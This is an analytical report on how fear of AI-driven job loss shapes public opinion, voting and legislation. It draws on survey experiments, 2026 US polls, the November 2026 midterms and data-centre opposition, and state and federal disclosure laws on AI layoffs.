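Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of using the technology rather than reading about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do them without it. Participants improved a badly written email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. They then answered questions about their jobs, AI and social policy.

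| Statement | Agreed without ChatGPT | Effect of using ChatGPT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| I am likely to lose my job to someone with better technology skills, or because mine are not good enough | 9% | +0.2 |
| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace me | 19% | −2.7 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 |
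| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 |

The effects on fear of job loss were not statistically significant, but the other four were. The estimates make an average increase of more than about 4 points in either fear unlikely.

Even so, the people who had used ChatGPT wanted more from the government. Their support for publicly provided training was 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale, as if about one person in five had moved up a point. Support was also 0.14 points higher for government-guaranteed jobs and 0.13 points higher for guaranteeing the unemployed a reasonable standard of living, though both effects were only marginally significant. They also placed themselves 0.33 points further to the left on a scale from 0 to 10. The published version of *Rage against the machine?* (2025) limits its main policy claim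 to "activating" measures, such as retraining.

Haslberger and colleagues conclude that concern for society outweighed self-interest. They had preregistered a prediction that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs, but not one about concern for society. The average results fit their conclusion well, because support for training rose without any rise in fear.

The results for smaller groups fit it less well. Among people without a degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone with better technology skills rose from about 6% to 14%, and support for helping the unemployed rose by 0.30 points. Among women, the same fear fell from 13% to 7%, and support for helping the unemployed fell by 0.29 points. In both groups, support moved in the same direction as fear, as self-interest would predict. However, only 213 participants had no degree, so the change in their fears reflects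 the answers of a handful of people.

Participants also explained in their own words what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and government help, and more about the limits of AI. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they may have seen less need for large-scale intervention, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using ChatGPT made them more worried about other people's jobs.

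The tasks themselves may also have affected the results. Both groups read arguments for and against a basic income, but only one could ask ChatGPT to assess them. ChatGPT's answers could have changed that group's views on social policy without making them think about who loses from AI. Repeating the experiment with texts on an unrelated subject would test this.

The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that few workplaces had fully adopted AI tools in mid-2023. Self-interest may matter more once people know whether they are likely to win or lose from AI.

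### Why parties have said little about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the leaders of the main parties in the United States, Germany and Italy have rarely mentioned AI or automation in their Facebook posts or election programmes. They surveyed 11,418 people in these countries in October and early November 2024 to find out whether this was because voters had no interest in the subject or because politicians had little to gain from raising it.

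People in the control group were interested in the issue. Of the 3,304 respondents in that group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. But few knew much about the technology, and only 24% correctly answered that language models work by prediction.

The other participants each read one of three statements by a fictional politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each statement changed the answers compared with reading nothing.

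| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement made people want more government action but didn't make them more willing to sign anything. The other two statements made people less willing to sign, mainly those who had no clear view of AI beforehand.

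The statements also weakened people's existing opinions. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, while the pessimistic one mostly raised concern about jobs among optimists. Among those still willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share choosing a balanced one over an optimistic or pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues argue that a party gains little by campaigning on AI, because talking about it moves voters towards the middle instead of rallying them.

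This is a reasonable explanation for parties' silence in 2024, but it may not last. The politician in the experiment was fictional, so participants could not simply side with their own party. Willingness to sign also fell much more clearly in the United States, by about 5 points for both the optimistic and balanced statements. In Germany and Italy it fell by 1 to 3 points, which was not significant in either country.

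#### Whose jobs people had in mind

None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. Demand for intervention changed anyway, which Battiston and colleagues take as evidence of concern for society. Their results for people over 65 support this. The pessimistic statement raised that group's willingness to sign a petition by about 7 points, although most people of that age have retired.

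Support for particular policies is harder to interpret, because every statement, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, education and limits on large technology companies. If people wanted insurance against a threat, the pessimistic statement should have increased support for redistribution clearly more than the optimistic one, but it did not. Support for taxing robots, however, was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

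Self-interest may matter more when the threat is specific to a person's job. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. Both findings could be right, since a video of a model processing a payroll gives a payroll clerk more reason to think about her own job than a general statement about the economy does.

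In the same three-country survey, the statements reduced polarisation overall but increased it among people in occupations highly exposed to language models. The issue could therefore become more divisive if more people come to see their own work as exposed.

### Demands for regulation or withdrawal from politics

People who fear losing their jobs to AI might press for taxes on AI and limits on its use, or they might decide that politics cannot help them and stop taking part.

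For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by how they thought AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills and benefit only firms. Another 33.5% expected it to complement workers' skills. People in the first group were more likely to favour taxing and regulating AI and reducing immigration, while those in the second were more likely to favour education and retraining.

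These are correlations, but the British experiment, which assigned AI use at random, found a similar pattern. People who used ChatGPT came to see it as more beneficial, supported training more and wanted fewer limits on AI. Whether people see AI as a replacement or a complement may therefore affect both which policies they want and how much they want the government to do.

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) found evidence of political withdrawal in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. They first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries (an earlier preprint gives 37,097). People who thought that AI replaces more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers accounted for political and social differences. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears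 About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only slightly on the pessimistic side of the midpoint.

Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the United States to test whether the belief itself has political effects. Participants saw either a future in which AI replaces human labour or one in which it creates new jobs. In both countries, those who saw AI replace labour reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog calls the UK effect "very large" but gives no figure, so the effect is hard to compare with those of a few percentage points in the petition experiment.

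Without a third group that saw neither scenario, the comparison also cannot show whether the bad news lowered trust or the good news raised it. University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* adds that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. People may have lost faith in governments' ability to protect them, or they may have become more pessimistic in general.

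The two sets of results on political engagement seem to conflict. In the petition experiment, people who read the pessimistic statement were about 4 points more willing to sign than those who read the optimistic one, but Granulo and colleagues found the reverse for willingness to engage with AI politically.

The texts participants read may explain the difference. The pessimistic statement in the petition experiment came from a politician who promised to protect workers, so it offered a remedy along with the threat. The scenarios in the other study described what AI would do to jobs. People may withdraw when they see only a threat but stay engaged when someone proposes to deal with it. An experiment could test this explanation by showing people the same forecast with and without a proposed remedy. Granulo similarly suggests in LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*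 (2026) that beliefs could change if people heard that democratic choices can shape AI's future.

People can also lose trust in politics and still want more regulation. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". The difference was largest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. This is again a correlation. Someone who thinks the system is rigged might stay home on election day or vote for a radical party.

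Jacobs also asked people what guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs, and a fifth said they would refuse even 120% of their salary. In the self-interest account, losing a job usually means losing income that benefits can replace. If work also provides purpose and company, people who fear losing their jobs may prefer policies that keep them in work, such as limits on AI.

### From stated opinions to action

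Survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do. In the petition experiment, almost 43% of the sample said they would sign, but only about 3% of the sample signed on the petition website. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read, so the effects on mobilisation are effects on the intention to sign. The effects on actual signing could be different.

The effects of a single short text also fade. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no difference in policy preferences between the groups. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government in the meantime may have masked any lasting effect. People who hear about AI and jobs every week could respond more strongly or stop paying attention.

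About a third of those who started the petition survey did not finish it. People with less education or lower incomes, and those outside the workforce, were more likely to drop out at the questions that checked whether they had understood the statement. Reweighting the sample to account for this made the results slightly stronger, but it can't correct for differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed that the survey did not measure.

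These experiments also change what people know or expect without changing their jobs. A secretary who reads about redundancies may respond differently from one who has just been made redundant, and researchers cannot ethically test this by taking away people's jobs at random.

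## Polls, elections and laws since language models spread

Survey experiments measure how people react to a warning about AI and jobs, while national polls measure how many people are already worried. In 2026 polls, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and wanted the government to do more about it. However, the groups most worried about their own jobs were often not the strongest supporters of regulation. In the November midterm elections, candidates who campaigned against the AI industry talked mostly about data centres and power bills.

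### Who wants more regulation

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone survey of 1,397 US adults. Interviewers asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI" and whether AI was likely to increase or decrease job opportunities. They also asked people with jobs how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete. The table gives percentages, and the middle column combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

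| Group | Expects fewer job opportunities | Concerned about own job (employed people only) | Says government is not doing enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 30 | 74 |
| Men | 65 | 23 | 72 |
| Women | 74 | 39 | 75 |
| Four-year degree | 73 | 30 | 80 |
| No four-year degree | 68 | 30 | 71 |
| Born 1997–2008 (Gen Z) | 81 | 26 | 78 |
| Born 1946–1964 | 66 | 35 | 74 |
| Democrats | 78 | 24 | 88 |
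| Republicans | 61 | 26 | 59 |

Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about their own jobs but 29 points apart on regulation. Women were 16 points more likely than men to worry about their own job, but only 3 points more likely to say the government was doing too little.

Gen Z respondents were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, but less likely than average to fear for their own. This may be partly because only people with jobs answered the second question, which leaves out young people who have not been hired. The differences between generations are also uncertain, because only 800 respondents had a job.

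A second survey shows an even weaker link between personal worry and demand for regulation. In February and March, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults how worried they were about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. It also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The percentages below come from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

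| Age | Worried about own job or hours | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 70 |
| 30–49 | 44 | 57 |
| 50–64 | 28 | 65 |
| 65 and over | 8 | 73 |

People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their work and the least likely to want more regulation. Those over 65, most of whom did not have jobs, were the most likely to want it. Within each age group, worried people may still favour regulation more than others. But fear for one's own job cannot explain why older people wanted it most. This pattern fits experimental evidence that people are often concerned for society.

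### How the wording changes the answer

The Annenberg and Quinnipiac figures for people who fear for their jobs are both about 30%, but they are shares of different groups. Annenberg's 29% is a share of all adults, 30% of whom said they were not working. Among those who were working, the share is 29/70, or about 41%. This is higher than Quinnipiac's 30%, probably in part because more people can imagine losing some hours than their whole job becoming obsolete.

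Wording also affects the gap between the parties. It was 29 points when Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough, and 24 points in the Annenberg survey from the same months. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, a gap of 5 points. The larger gaps probably reflect opinions of President Trump as well as of AI, because asking what the government has done can lead people to judge a Republican administration.

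Some poll questions combine two demands. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter who wants safety tests for AI models and one who wants to stop layoffs would both say yes.

Many of the people who want regulation doubt that it will work. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities in every age group and education level doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

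### Whether the groups that lose are the groups that object

So far, the measured losses have fallen mainly on young people trying to enter exposed occupations and on freelancers. Women in clerical jobs would find it hardest to recover from losing their jobs. Polls cover some of these groups more than others.

Young people have become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found in June 2026 that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%. Between 2024 and 2026, payroll records also showed a widening gap in young people's employment. But people aged 30 to 64 were just as pessimistic about jobs, even though their employment in exposed occupations had not fallen in the same way.

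Blue Rose Research (2026), however, found young people more optimistic than older people when it asked 6,594 people in March about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence". Among those aged 18 to 34, 47% were optimistic and 36% pessimistic, a more optimistic balance than among people over 50. The age group is wider than Pew's and the question does not mention jobs or daily life, so young people may like the technology and still expect it to make work harder to find.

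Neither Quinnipiac nor Annenberg separates secretaries from other office workers, or freelancers from employees. The closest group to clerical workers in the available polling is women without degrees, who hold many clerical jobs. In an April Fox News poll, 60% of them had an unfavourable view of AI, close to the 61% among Democrats and 64% among independents. That is consistent with clerical workers turning against AI, but most women without degrees are not clerical workers.

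People who have lost work to AI are too few to explain the demand for regulation. In the survey that Dixon reported, about 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI. Even if 3% of all adults had lost one and all of them wanted more regulation, they would account for only 3 of the 74 percentage points in Quinnipiac's poll.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats made large gains in the midterms, including Senate seats in Ohio and South Carolina and the governorship of Texas. About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which let voters choose from a list of issues, 1% picked AI as the biggest issue and 4% as the biggest or second biggest. Cost of living was first or second for 46%, and jobs and the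 economy for 23%. Voters afraid of losing their jobs to AI might have chosen "jobs and the economy", so the 4% probably understates worry about AI.

Voters did have strong opinions about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. In exit polls, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*). Large majorities nationally and in every closely fought Senate race opposed having one built in their community. Most opponents voted Democratic. Most Republicans were also opposed, but those who were still voted mainly for Republicans, so for many people the issue did not decide their vote.

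Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Newsweek had rated members of Congress on a scale from AI sceptics to "boosters", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That is weak evidence without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if their views on AI made no difference. They could also have lost because they belonged to the president's party, since about 4 in 10 voters told the AP they wanted to express opposition to Trump.

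### Power bills, land and jobs

The campaign against data centres was mostly about money and local resources. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against them, according to Newsweek. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused his opponent of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, had called for an end to data centres' sales tax exemption, worth a projected $3.3 billion. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that voters resented tax breaks for builders while their own electricity and water costs rose.

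Polls that ask people for their reasons show similar results, but the answer options in some of them allowed no other result. Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Job losses were not an option. Supporters chose from a different list, and 77% of them picked job creation.

Open-ended questions are therefore better evidence. When Gallup asked people to explain their views on data centers in their own words, about half of opponents mentioned heavy use of resources such as water and energy. Supporters most often mentioned economic benefits (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*). In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, supporters most often used the words "jobs", "community" and "future", while opponents most often used "water", "resources" and "environment".

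People thus mention jobs mainly as a reason to build data centres. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that unions have generally been more favourable to data centres than the public because building them provides well-paid work. An electrician may get two years' work on a data centre whose computers later do part of a secretary's job.

Opposition to data centres has also grown more than demand for AI regulation. When Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in June and July, opposition to local data centres had risen from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI had risen only from 65% to 68%, which could be due to chance. If fear for jobs were the main cause of the opposition, demand for regulation should have risen more. Some people may still oppose a data centre partly because they dislike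 AI, since a nearby building is easier to stop than a technology.

### Laws on layoffs and hiring

Most new measures on AI and jobs require employers to disclose information. Three US states now make companies say when AI is a reason for layoffs, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). California's law, signed on 30 September 2026, covers mass layoffs, relocations and closures caused by AI or other automated technology. The law does not change the 60 days' notice, the penalties or the size of layoff that requires a notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its layoff form whether automation played a part.

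These notices rely on employers to report their own reasons, and they omit people whom the firm never hired. Two bills would require broader reporting. New York's AI Labor Information Act would require firms with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Both houses passed it in June, and in late August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and posts left unfilled because of AI to the Department of Labor.

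Measures that would compensate or protect workers have made less progress. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Department of Labor to use existing discretionary funds for rapid retraining of people displaced by AI. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies. South Korea came closer to such a tax in 2017, when it announced that it would reduce the tax deduction for firms that invest in automation.

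Since 2021, German law has explicitly required employers to inform the works council, a body elected by the staff, when they plan to use AI. The council can bring in an expert to assess the technology. If a major reorganisation follows, it can negotiate a plan to compensate those who lose out. The council represents current employees, so job applicants benefit only indirectly.

The main bills on advanced AI before Congress focus on risks other than job loss. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A model that reliably does a bookkeeper's job is not dangerous in this sense, and the bills' main provisions do not cover layoffs, hiring or retraining. The SAFE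 AI Act would allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which might slow automation as a side effect. Voters who support AI regulation because they fear for their jobs could therefore get a strict law that does little to protect those jobs.

### Why losses may not become political pressure

People who were never hired have no employer to strike against, no union and no former colleagues in the same position. Most cannot know that AI was the reason they weren't hired. The best-known count of AI job losses, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, also leaves them out. Giella reports that the firm attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure is 21% of all the cuts the firm counted, but less than 0.1% of American jobs.

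Young people also have limited influence on elections. In the *AP Voter Poll* (Sanders, Lodhi and Yoo, 2026), about 7 in 10 voters under 30 backed the Democrat for the House, after splitting roughly evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. Because they made up only about 1 in 10 voters, a 20-point shift among them moves the national result by about 2 points.

There are more clerical workers, but they are spread across nearly every town and employer, so their losses may attract less attention than a factory closure. Freelancers are even harder to organise, because US labour law gives independent contractors no right to bargain collectively.

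Hollywood writers show that people who move from project to project can organise if the law treats them as employees. After a five-month strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that barred studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. But few office workers have a union with that much power. A contract that only forbids layoffs may also shift the harm to job applicants.

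Well-paid workers in exposed jobs could campaign effectively against AI, but many expect to gain from it. In an Ipsos poll for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, nearly half of workers with degrees thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with about one in five with a high school education or less (NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026)). Census Bureau figures in AEI's *Who benefits from AI* show that 52% of graduates who have used AI feel more productive, compared with 31% of users with only a high school diploma. Programmers who get more done with AI have little reason to join secretaries in opposing it, though that could change if their own firms cut staff.

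Voters worried about jobs also had no obvious party to choose. Newsweek's ratings of Republicans and Democrats in Congress were close on AI's effect on jobs and far apart only on data centres. In the April Fox News poll, 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a gap within the margin of error.

### Whether fear is enough

Politicians may respond to fear of job losses long before researchers can measure the losses. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, written soon after the AI Action Plan, that fear of losing work usually matters more in politics than actually losing it. Polls give this some support, since about ten times as many workers fear for their jobs as say they have lost one to AI. California also passed its disclosure law even though payroll data showed no widespread displacement. Research on the radical right suggests that people who fear losing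 status change their votes more than people already in hardship.

But Leicht doubts that fear for jobs will lead to strong regulation of AI. Politicians can promise other remedies, and Republicans can point to construction jobs at data centres while office jobs disappear mainly in Democratic cities. He expected Democrats to attack AI and large technology companies over jobs. In November Democrats attacked the companies and won, but their attacks were mostly about electricity prices and tax breaks. These affect every household that pays a power bill, while the jobs that firms have stopped offering affect far fewer people, many of whom do not know it.
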